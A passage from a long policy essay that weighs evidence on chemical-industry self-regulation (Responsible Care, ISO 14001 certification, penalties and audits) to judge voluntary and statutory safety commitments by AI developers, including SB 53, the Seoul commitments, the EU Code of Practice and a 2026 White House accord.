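Gunningham admits that under co-regulation, an industry may find ways to evade the spirit of rules it helped to write, and the employees who enforce them inside a company may not be independent enough. He hopes that audits, public information and government oversight will compensate, and he insists that the government must be prepared to punish firms that abuse its trust. He agrees with King and Lenox about penalties but not about who sets the standard, because their informed outsider could be a newspaper, while he also wants a legal minimum.

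### Norms, peers and reputation can change conduct

Gunningham also helped make the case for self-regulation. In *Industry self-regulation* (Gunningham and Rees, 1997), he and Rees argue that it can work well in some contexts. They think economists overlooked this by studying individuals more than groups, and regulatory theorists dismissed self-regulation too soon. Rees examined the chemical industry separately in *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry* (1997). "Communitarian" here means that the firms in an industry govern themselves as a community, with shared values and obligations to each other.

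King and Lenox explain how this account is supposed to work, though they ended up doubting it. Besides embarrassing firms that lag behind, a programme may change how managers see their jobs. Responsible Care's codes on distribution and product stewardship encouraged managers who were used to thinking about what happened inside the plant to consider a chemical's whole life. Companies can also copy each other. If one firm finds a cheaper way to cut waste, a workshop can spread it to others, which have good reason to use it without being threatened.

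The Canadian association made the moral ambition explicit by calling Responsible Care "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking", in a document that Moffet and colleagues quote. *Industry codes as agents of change* (Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld, 1999) describes such codes as attempts to build a "collective identity" among members. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that employees may see their own organisation's standards as more reasonable and legitimate than outside rules, and so follow them more willingly. A scientist who helped write the promise about the laboratory test might fight to keep it, but care less about a test imposed by the State of California.

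Nash separates a code's ambitions from its trustworthiness, meaning how reliably it leads to the actions it describes. The American textile industry's code called for members only to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental problems. The chemical distributors' code required members to stop doing business with customers whose practices conflicted with it. Both codes aimed to influence other firms, but only the distributors' code required members to take action that might lose them sales.

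A firm does not need to be virtuous either. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), a study of trucking, lists the motives that earlier research had found. Firms respond to the likelihood of legal punishment, the risk that the public will turn against them ("social license pressures"), and their managers' own commitment to obeying the law. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, defended Responsible Care in similar terms. He thought that the chemical industry had made extraordinary progress, mostly with reluctance, and that people and institutions generally improve when somebody puts pressure on them. He included regulators among those who apply the pressure, so his defence hardly supports leaving companies alone.

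The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski offer a less moral explanation, treating a voluntary programme as a club. Members must do more than the law requires, and in return they share a reputation that outsiders can't use. That reputation is valuable only if the club's rules are demanding and it stops members from shirking, since a member that cheats damages the reputation of them all. On this account, a programme can succeed without the state, provided the club monitors its own members.

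If a club already works, turning its rules into law may add little and make it less efficient. Bowen (2019) summarises the familiar argument that self-regulation can reach a public goal at lower cost because the people who make the decisions have the best information and expertise. Bowen also notes mounting evidence that industry-led schemes often fail to solve the problems they target. Lenox emphasises sanctions, but thinks compulsory industry standards would look much like ordinary regulation and keep few of the efficiencies of self-regulation.

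Binding law might also make companies less candid. A developer whose biological test missed a dangerous ability could help its rivals by explaining the mistake. But if the Attorney General might use the explanation to show that the developer had broken its framework, a lawyer would probably tell the staff to say nothing. SB 53 reduces this danger somewhat by keeping incident reports out of public records, but the reports still go to the state, which can sue.

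Defenders of Responsible Care have sometimes answered critics by pointing to changes in the programme rather than to norms. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council, who replied to Lenox's research that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. That is a fair answer to a study of the old codes. It also suggests that by 2002 the industry wanted outsiders to check at least part of its work.

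### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement and the latest attempt at industry self-policing in AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord followed the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Responsible Care also followed a crisis, the gas leak at Bhopal, which was far deadlier.

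The companies agreed to four layers of controls, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
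3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that safety "is how trust is earned", which implies that a company that depends on trust has a commercial reason to be safe, even if nobody can fine it.

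The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Rees and other defenders of self-regulation would recommend something close to this, since regular meetings let companies compare methods and notice who is falling behind. Gunningham thought that self-regulation could succeed without the state only where the companies were few, their interests largely matched the public's, and they strongly felt that they would succeed or fail together. There are only six companies here, but it is harder to say whether they feel this way, given how fiercely they compete.

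The accord goes further than the original Responsible Care by calling for outside assessment from the start. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn little. Gunningham would presumably ask what standard the auditor should apply, and King and Lenox would ask what happens to a company that ignores the auditor's findings.

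Supporting the accord doesn't commit anyone to the belief that self-policing is enough. Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start".

### Five disputed questions

The four views can overlap. A person could want fines and licensed auditors and still worry that fines will make companies promise less. But the views rest on different beliefs about how companies behave, and they differ mainly on five questions.

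1. **Do poor performers join voluntary programmes, and do members improve?** King and Lenox's explanation needs members to have fallen short when nobody could punish them. If members improved anyway, peer pressure and norms deserve more credit.
2. **Does outside certification improve performance?** ISO 14001 is a useful case because auditors certify sites against a standard that sets no required level of performance. If certified sites improve, auditors may help even without the legal minimum that Gunningham wanted.
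3. **Do developers promise less once the law can enforce their promises?** Comparing frameworks from before and after SB 53 can show whether they became weaker. It is harder to tell whether a developer weakened its framework from fear of a fine or because it wanted to keep up with competitors.
4. **Is the legal penalty strong enough to change conduct?** An amoral calculator would weigh the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it against the profit from an earlier release. If the fine is trivial, SB 53 may test the effect of publicity more than the effect of punishment.
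5. **Do findings about chemical plants apply to AI developers?** King and Lenox had data because chemical plants must report their toxic releases to a public record, the Toxics Release Inventory. They warn that Responsible Care is a single case, and that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible.

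## Whether poor performers join, and whether members improve, when nobody is punished

The US government began collecting pollution figures from individual plants shortly before Responsible Care started. Since 1987, manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report their toxic releases to the Toxics Release Inventory if they make or process 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds. Because members and non-members report in the same way, King and Lenox could test whether dirtier firms joined and whether members then cleaned up faster than other firms.

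The inventory doesn't record how much a plant produces, so they matched it to a business directory that listed employee numbers. They found a match for 3,606 of 4,221 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, and followed them from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 were members by 1996. Members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

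### Comparing a dirty plant with a clean one

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because the inventory includes both phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, and methanol, and a simple total would count a pound of each equally. The weight is one divided by the number of pounds that a plant can spill before federal rules require emergency action. The limit for arsenic is one pound, so each pound counts as 1. The limit for isopropyl alcohol is 5,000 pounds, so each pound counts as 0.0002.

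A large plant will usually release more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each sector and year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. They then compared that prediction with what the plant reported. Suppose that two plants in the same sector have 200 employees each:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
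| Release in a year | 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol | 50 pounds of arsenic |
| Toxicity weight per pound | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Weighted emissions | 2 | 50 |
| Predicted emissions | 20 | 20 |
| Difference from prediction | −18 | +30 |

Plant A releases 200 times as many pounds as Plant B, but Plant B has 25 times the weighted emissions. The last step is to divide each difference by the typical spread of such differences. If the spread is 20, Plant A scores −0.9 and Plant B scores +1.5. King and Lenox call this score relative emissions. A positive score means a plant is dirtier than expected. A company with half its production at each plant would score 0.3.

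A plant can reduce its pollution and still get a worse score. If Plant B's weighted emissions fall to 40 the next year, while the prediction for such plants falls to 5, its score rises to 1.75. By King and Lenox's formula, it has cut its emissions by 22%, but it has fallen further behind its sector. King and Lenox therefore measured both absolute improvement (the change in a firm's own emissions) and relative improvement (the change in its score).

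Experts disagree about how to weight toxicity. A scale from Purdue University had a correlation of only 0.13 with the one King and Lenox used, but they report that switching to it didn't change their findings.

### Dirtier firms were likelier to be members

In 1990, firms that were dirty for their sector were likelier to belong to Responsible Care, and so were firms in dirty sectors. Large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names also joined more often. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students in New York which companies and brands they recognised.)

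Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, but the effect was not very large. In King and Lenox's model, a firm with average characteristics had about a 3% chance of being a member in 1990. The chance was about 5% for a firm one standard deviation dirtier than its sector's average, and about 9% for a firm one standard deviation larger than average. Members were therefore mainly big chemical companies, and dirty firms were overrepresented among them.

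Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out. But the firms that left during those years were dirtier too, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean members were leaving to protect their reputations.

Some of the pattern may come from the measurements. Members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. They may also have needed fewer workers for the same output. Because the prediction depends on the number of employees, a plant with fewer workers would look dirtier than one that made and released the same amount with more. A dirty firm might also join to learn from cleaner ones, so its membership doesn't prove that it wanted a smoke screen.

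### Members did not clean up faster

In King and Lenox's main regressions, members' relative emissions improved 0.045 a year more slowly than non-members'. That is small on a scale where Plants A and B are 2.4 apart, though it would add up to 0.27 over six years. The comparison allows for how dirty each firm was to begin with, which matters because dirty firms usually improved faster the following year. They may still have had cheap improvements to make, or may have just had an unusually bad year.

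Some other difference between members and non-members could still explain the regression results. For example, if many members owned old plants that were hard to clean up, they would have improved slowly whether or not they had joined, but the regressions would attribute the slow improvement to Responsible Care.

King and Lenox therefore also used a method called fixed effects, which compares each firm only with itself in other years. If a firm's plants were old throughout the period, their age can't affect the result. The estimate for firms was −0.070 (95% confidence interval about −0.15 to +0.01), which was worse for Responsible Care but much less precise and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for individual plants was close to zero.

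The loss of significance could mean that membership had little effect, or that the method had too little information to detect an effect. The method can estimate the effect only from firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and there were few of them. A firm that belonged for the whole period has no year without membership to compare.

The data on plant size were also poor. King and Lenox estimated it for earlier years partly from a production figure that plants reported to the inventory. In an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors make a real effect, good or bad, harder to find.

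Absolute emissions provide stronger evidence. Before the programme began, members and non-members were improving at about the same rate. From 1990, non-members improved about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members improved only about 2 points faster. This gap remained significant with fixed effects. The fixed-effects test had more usable data here because the programme was new to every existing member in 1990, so firms that had belonged to the association for decades could also be compared before and after it began.

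Even this comparison has only a few years of data from before the programme, and something else may have pushed non-members to improve. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care itself may have done so by drawing campaigners' and neighbours' attention to the firms outside it. In that case, the programme had a benefit that comparing members with non-members would not show. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

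The evidence is fairly strong that members did not clean up faster than other firms. The evidence that membership slowed them down is weaker, and King and Lenox call that finding "weakly supported". Their data also cannot show that the lack of penalties was to blame, because no member faced a credible threat of expulsion, so there were no punished members for comparison.

### An association that expelled members

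A 2003 study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, which Lenox summarises, made that kind of comparison across four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, as in Responsible Care, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The associations that avoided attracting dirty firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the others did not.

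Lenox suggests that a firm has little reason to join for appearances if it expects to be expelled. Expulsion would probably look worse than never having joined. He treats this as speculation, and four programmes are too few to support a firmer conclusion, especially since they differ in industry, code and cost of compliance. Expulsion could also make a programme look cleaner by removing dirty members, even if it never discouraged anyone from applying.

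The finding supports part of the case for penalties, but it only concerns which firms belong to a programme. The members may all be clean firms even if the programme did not make any of them cleaner.

### Allowing for the firms' own choice

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, and their reasons may also have affected how quickly they could cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 chemical plants owned by 1,759 firms.

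They used instrumental variables. An instrument affects whether a firm joins, and affects the outcome only through joining. Their draft gives the example of Dow, which might face local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow would have to spend that money anyway, so joining Responsible Care would cost it less, and if it joined, its plant in Louisiana would become part of the programme too. But the pressure in New Jersey would give Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier when their owners have such reasons to join, the programme is the likely cause.

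This instrument doesn't work for a firm with only one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used others, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

On average, members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of reductions. Members' plants may still have become cleaner over time, but they polluted more than they would have outside the programme.

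If members had adopted Responsible Care only symbolically, their plants should have polluted about as much as comparable non-member plants. Higher pollution looks more like moral hazard.

The figure's reliability depends on the instruments. If Dow developed a cleaner process for New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the pressure in New Jersey would have reduced Louisiana's pollution directly, and the estimate would be wrong. The estimated effect also changed as the research went on. In the early draft, which covered 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase of 7–9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. They didn't find that members' plants improved on average in either the draft or the later version. In the draft, they found that the programme had reduced pollution at a small group of plants and increased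 it at a much larger group.

### Accidents may have fallen

Frontier safety frameworks mainly aim to prevent rare disasters, so industrial accidents are a closer comparison than routine pollution. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimate that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by 69%.

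The study counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which firms must report to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 212 of them, either investigators cited a safety violation related to the Responsible Care codes, or the accident involved a fire, an explosion, a chemical leak or high pressure.

Members' plants had more accidents than other plants. The programme looks successful only when that number is compared with the model's estimate of how many accidents the same plants would have had outside it.

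| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All | Related to the codes or to process safety | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, actual | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Members' plants, actual | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Members' plants, estimated without Responsible Care | 4.31 | 6.70 | 1.10 |
| Members' plants, estimated with Responsible Care | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The estimated reduction is the difference between the last two rows, about three accidents a year per 100 plants. The model accounts for a plant's size, industry, pollution, unionisation, neighbourhood and record of inspections and fines.

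Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required chemical plants to control these pollutants with the best available technology. A firm that had to spend the money anyway could join Responsible Care at little extra cost and gain the publicity. They argue that the rules wouldn't have affected accidents directly, because burning off fumes before they leave a chimney doesn't stop pressure building up in a tank. That is plausible, although a firm that emits a lot of hazardous gas may also run more dangerous processes, in ways the model doesn't fully capture.

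The estimates themselves give stronger reasons for doubt. The reductions in the first two columns are significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use, and the reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant at all. The estimates are also inconsistent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds but 6.70 related to the codes or to process safety, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. They estimated each column separately from a small number of accidents, and at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

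A simpler method, which compares members' plants with similar plants outside the programme without using an instrumental variable, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. A reduction of that size would still be worthwhile, but this method can't correct for unrecorded differences between the plants.

The result also seems not to have lasted. In a 2014 conference draft, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have worked only in its early years, or that other firms had caught up. The earlier result may also have been partly due to chance.

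### Why accidents and pollution might differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think self-interest explains the difference. An explosion can destroy a firm's own equipment, injure its workers and raise its insurance premiums. Releasing a toxic chemical may cost the firm nothing, especially if no law limits it. Preventing accidents can also be cheaper than cutting pollution, which may require redesigning the plant. Managers can often prevent accidents by paying more attention, and workers have good reason to help.

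Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that firms needed Responsible Care to do something already good for them because senior managers overlook safety until something draws their attention to it. In their view, the programme drew that attention through the chief executive's yearly signature, the self-audits and pressure from leading firms. A signature can remind an executive to ask about small repairs, such as a worn valve, but it doesn't fund large investments, such as a new production line.

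If they are right, the programme should have most reduced the accidents that its codes addressed. The estimates do show a larger fall in those accidents, but they are a poor test because they can't all be true.

Government regulation, rather than Responsible Care, might explain some of the fall. Li and colleagues note that in 1992 OSHA introduced a standard for managing dangerous chemical processes. The standard would have mattered most at the most hazardous plants, and members seem to have owned a disproportionate share of these. The model controls for inspections, fines and changes that affected every plant in a given year. But its estimate of Responsible Care's effect could still include the effect of a rule that changed dangerous plants more than safe ones.

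The self-interest explanation is the most useful one for thinking about AI, even though the evidence for it is thin. If it is right, a developer that faces no penalties will be better at keeping the promises that serve its own interests. It has good reason to protect a model's weights from theft anyway, because they are its most valuable property. It has less reason to wait three weeks for an independent test of whether a model could help with biological weapons, because waiting delays its revenue and mostly benefits other people. Penalties should make the most difference to promises like the one to wait for testing.

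### Who signs up in AI

In some ways, the companies that made the Seoul commitments resemble the chemical firms that joined Responsible Care. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Most are large or well known, and AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so damage to the industry's reputation would hurt them badly.

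It is much harder to tell whether the less careful developers were more likely to sign. Frontier AI has no public record of how safely each company behaves, comparable to the Toxics Release Inventory for chemical plants. Few leading developers are outside the commitments to compare with those inside, although the Chinese company DeepSeek is one. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that almost all firms in a concentrated industry tend to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. Frontier AI fits that description well, so knowing that a developer signed reveals little about how careful it is.

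The commitments provide a simple example of symbolic adoption. Twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework, but months after the deadline METR counted only twelve. Some of the others may have made the promise without having a model powerful enough to make a framework seem urgent.

Companies were more selective about the EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary but backed by a regulator. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act required.

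So Meta accepted the commitments nobody could enforce and refused the ones a regulator would use. This resembles what Lenox and Nash found, since programmes with consequences seem to attract different members. But Meta's choice doesn't show that it was a poor performer avoiding scrutiny. Its stated objection was legal, it had published its own safety framework, and it remained bound by the AI Act. xAI's choice fits the theory even less well, because it accepted the safety chapter and objected to other parts of the code, including the copyright rules.

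Lenox uses the term "loners" for firms that take action on their own but stay out of the industry's programme. He suggests that some don't join because it would disrupt the system they already use. Joining Responsible Care might even have harmed a clean chemical firm's reputation, since some Wall Street analysts thought the programme's members had overcautious managers. Meta could be a loner, or it could have refused to sign because it wanted fewer obligations. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how it tests and protects its models.

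### When joining is compulsory

A law such as SB 53 largely removes this selection problem, because a careless developer can't join to improve its image or stay out to avoid the rules. Coverage therefore doesn't indicate whether a company is careful. The finding that dirtier firms joined Responsible Care has little direct bearing on statutory frameworks, and the findings about how members behaved after joining are more relevant.

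Moral hazard could persist when a voluntary programme becomes law. Suppose someone uses a model to carry out an attack, and the developer replies that it published the framework the state required and followed it fully. A court might not accept that defence, but it sounds better than saying the developer followed a code written by its own trade association. If managers expect this defence to protect them, employees may find it harder to get money for an expensive test that the framework doesn't mention.

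Symbolic adoption could also continue, because a developer can comply without changing anything if it writes down only what it already does, like the "drifters" among the chemical firms. A developer that publishes promises it doesn't intend to keep, however, now breaks the law.

Some Responsible Care members probably ignored the codes. Others could have kept every promise and still improved no faster than firms outside the programme, because each firm chose its own targets. The pollution studies can't show which kind of symbolic adoption was more common. A fine for breaking promises would have put pressure on the firms that ignored the codes, but not on those that had promised very little.

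## Whether outside certification improves performance

Outside audits are another way to catch firms that break their promises, and researchers have had two chances to measure the audits' effect. In the United States, 1,645 facilities held ISO 14001 certificates by 2001, so researchers could compare them with similar uncertified plants. In 2005 the American Chemistry Council made outside audits compulsory for Responsible Care members, and researchers could compare the same plants before and after the change.

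In both programmes the auditor checks whether an organisation has a working management system, but studies disagree about whether the plant then pollutes less.

### Running a system and having it certified

According to *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements*, the vast majority of facilities that adopt all or part of an environmental management system never have an outsider certify it. Simply comparing certified plants with all the others therefore confuses the benefit of the system with the benefit of the audit. Suppose a metal-plating shop began measuring its waste water in 1994 and was certified in 1998. If its pollution fell steadily throughout, certification can't explain much of the improvement, although the auditor's annual visits may have discouraged the shop from stopping the measurements.

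Certification is also expensive. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, report that setting up a system and having it audited costs one facility between $25,000 and over $100,000. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them that large facilities spent about $1 million. Managers at three certified plants complained about the paperwork. An audit can also reveal a breach of the law, which a regulator might then punish.

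In return, the plant gets a reputation for taking the environment seriously. One of the three managers thought a certificate might sway someone choosing between two cars, while another doubted that consumers had heard of the standard. Regulators had heard of it, and the nine state and federal officials Potoski and Prakash spoke to all took a certificate as a sign of some commitment. One of them said, though, that very few regulators would pass a certified plant without scrutiny.

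Potoski and Prakash also give several reasons to expect little from ISO 14001. A plant with a poor record can join and keep its certificate without obeying the law any better. They saw no real way to punish a plant that neglected the standard, only a yearly audit to renew the certificate.

### Certified plants and air pollution law

Despite these doubts, Potoski and Prakash found that certified plants obeyed the law better than they would have without certification. They studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance with air pollution rules. Regulators usually list a facility this way only after a warning and several other steps, so the listing indicates more than a trivial lapse.

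The plain averages hardly differ. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. (Even these figures need some caution. Potoski and Prakash also give 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which can't be right if 96% of the plants averaged 12.5%.)

The main estimate is much larger, at 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash describe as about 7%, or 25 days a year. It exceeds the plain gap because their model compares certified plants with an estimate of how the same plants would have behaved without certificates. By that estimate, they would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time, considerably more than other plants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percentage points, or 4 to 52 days a year, so the benefit could be anything from slight to very large.

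The model first predicts which plants will seek a certificate, then estimates compliance while allowing for that prediction. It also accounts for each plant's compliance in 1995 and 1996, its size and industry, its record of inspections and fines, and the state's policies. Plants with a middling compliance record were the most likely to get a certificate. Those that had been out of compliance about half the time had a 1.8% chance, compared with about 1% for plants that had always complied and for those that never had.

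Potoski and Prakash used a plant's toxic emissions as an instrument to separate the effect of certification from the reasons for seeking it. Heavier polluters were more likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash assume that emissions don't affect compliance in any other way, because clean air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting, not the amount a plant may release. That assumption is open to question, since a plant that emits a lot may have more equipment to maintain and more permits to breach. They report that dropping it doesn't change the result, but the model then relies on an assumption about how unmeasured differences between plants are distributed. Simpler methods also showed better compliance at certified plants, which is some reassurance.

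Potoski and Prakash suggest two ways in which certification could have helped. Some managers break rules out of ignorance. They might install a new boiler without realising that it needs a permit, and a system that requires someone to list the plant's legal duties would reveal the mistake. Other managers knowingly break rules and hope that nobody notices, which an auditor's visit makes riskier. The regulators and managers they interviewed often said that outside audits guarded against deliberate shirking, but the compliance data can't show which explanation is right.

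Potoski and Prakash's result on ISO 14001 is the most encouraging one for anyone who wants audits of AI developers, because the outcome they measured was compliance with the law. But that law was written outside the certification program, and they explicitly do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if government regulation were weaker.

### Certified plants and pollution

A plant can return to compliance by filing an overdue report, without emitting any less. A companion study, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), examines emissions directly. Across more than 3,000 facilities, certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for each plant's earlier emissions and compliance and its reasons for joining. On this evidence, ISO 14001's limited means of monitoring and punishing members, the "weak sword" of the title, were enough to reduce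 pollution somewhat.

King and Lenox, who had doubted Responsible Care, were also more sceptical about ISO 14001. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) examined 7,899 American manufacturing plants and distinguished between having a management system and having a certificate. It compared each plant's pollution with that of similar plants in its industry, as the Responsible Care study had done.

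Companies don't have to tell the government whether they have a management system, so King and colleagues inferred it from reports to the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants that report to the inventory also list changes they have made to reduce waste, and where the idea for each came from. If an idea came from an internal audit, for example, or from an employee under a formal suggestion scheme, King and colleagues counted the plant as having a working system.

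Certified plants were more likely to have a system by this measure, and plants with a system tended to improve the following year. But King and colleagues found no significant evidence that certification itself led to improvement.

They warn that this doesn't prove certificates are useless, since most of the plants had held theirs for only a few years. They also used a strict threshold, reporting results as significant only at the 1% level or better. The finding in favour of management systems has a weakness too, because a plant counted as having a system only if it reported a change that could reduce waste. If a plant replaces a leaky tank after an internal audit and its pollution then falls, the new tank may explain more of the drop than the management system does.

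King and colleagues think their findings are consistent with those of Potoski and Prakash, who did not separate the effect of the system from that of the certificate. This seems largely right. If a plant set up its system in order to be certified, comparing certified plants with the rest attributes the system's effects to the certificate, unless the study controls for the system. The comparison without that control may be more useful to a customer deciding whether to demand certificates from its suppliers, since some suppliers would never have set up a system otherwise. But King and colleagues say that many plants had adopted such practices before ISO 14001 existed, and those plants mostly used the certificate to show others what they were already doing.

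### Who wants a certificate

According to King and colleagues, the plants that sought certification were dirtier than their industry peers. Some members of the committee that set the standard had expected the opposite. They told Congress that certification would distinguish companies committed to environmental excellence from those doing the bare minimum.

That expectation resembles the economist Michael Spence's argument that a college diploma could identify productive workers even if college taught them nothing, provided that less productive people found it too hard or too expensive to get one. A certificate could identify clean plants in the same way if dirty plants found it too expensive. But a dirty plant may have more to gain from a management system, because it has more cheap improvements left to make and its customers may be pressing it to change. King and colleagues conclude that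 designing such standards involves a trade-off, because the more useful the required practices are to poor performers, the less a certificate indicates who performs well.

Certification did show customers that a supplier was working on the problem. Plants were more likely to certify if their probable buyers were far away, and there was some evidence that selling abroad had a similar effect. Plants that supplied car makers were much more likely to certify, though no more likely to have a management system. Regulatory pressure encouraged plants to adopt a system but had no consistent effect on certification. King and colleagues suggest that regulators could see for themselves what a plant was doing and so did not need the certificate.

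In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Michael Toffel studied thousands of American manufacturing plants and found that ISO 14001 had attracted the better performers, which then improved further. He contrasts this with earlier programmes that had no independent verification, and suggests that a programme may need verification before outsiders can learn anything reliable from it. If so, certification solves the adverse selection that King and Lenox found in Responsible Care.

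### Why the studies disagree

King and colleagues found that dirtier plants tended to certify, while Toffel found that cleaner ones did. In Potoski and Prakash's study of compliance, the least polluting plants were the least likely to join, which is closer to King and colleagues' result. The studies must differ in which plants they covered or how they compared them.

The choice of comparison group probably explains some of this. A paint factory could be dirtier than the average paint factory but cleaner than others of its size or in its own company, so whether it counts as a good performer depends on which group a researcher picks. Toffel reports that the size and significance of his own results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance, which weakens any single estimate, including his.

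The measure also matters because a manager who has just spent $100,000 on a certificate may not judge its benefits impartially. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reviews several early studies that found large benefits from ISO 14001. One used a questionnaire sent only to certified companies. Two others used surveys in which the people judging the results were probably the same people who had decided to certify.

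Certification may also help some plants and not others. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, a draft by Nemati, Zheng and Hu on American makers of transport equipment, found that certification reduced on-site releases at the 10% of sites that released the most, but did not reduce off-site releases. An average across all sites could easily hide that reduction.

Later research has not settled the matter. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had a management system based on ISO 14001 with 50 that did not, over 12 years. It allowed for improvements that firms had made before adopting the standard, and found no significant difference in the rate of improvement in any of six environmental areas. With so few firms, it could have missed a modest benefit. *Greener standards, cleaner production* (2025) linked greater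 adoption of ISO 14001 to lower energy intensity, lower greenhouse gas emissions and more use of renewable energy. Nemati and colleagues list four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance, including Darnall and Sides (2008). They also count King and colleagues among the four, which slightly oversimplifies that study's findings.

Audit quality could explain much of the disagreement, but neither Potoski and Prakash's compliance study nor King and colleagues' study measured it, and both treated every certificate as equal. Suppose that thorough audits reduce the time a plant spends out of compliance by ten percentage points, and careless audits don't reduce it at all. A sample with equal numbers of each would show an average reduction of five points, which would describe neither kind. King and colleagues point out that accounting scandals have shown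 that outside certification doesn't guarantee honesty, and that a plant can change its practices after the auditor leaves.

The evidence that certification improves legal compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces pollution. Stronger still is the evidence that certified plants usually have a real management system. It is still unclear whether the audit itself makes a plant cleaner.

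### Responsible Care's compulsory audits

Plants chose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, and much of the debate over its effect is about how to account for that choice. After 2005, Responsible Care members had less choice because they had to accept outside audits or leave the trade association.

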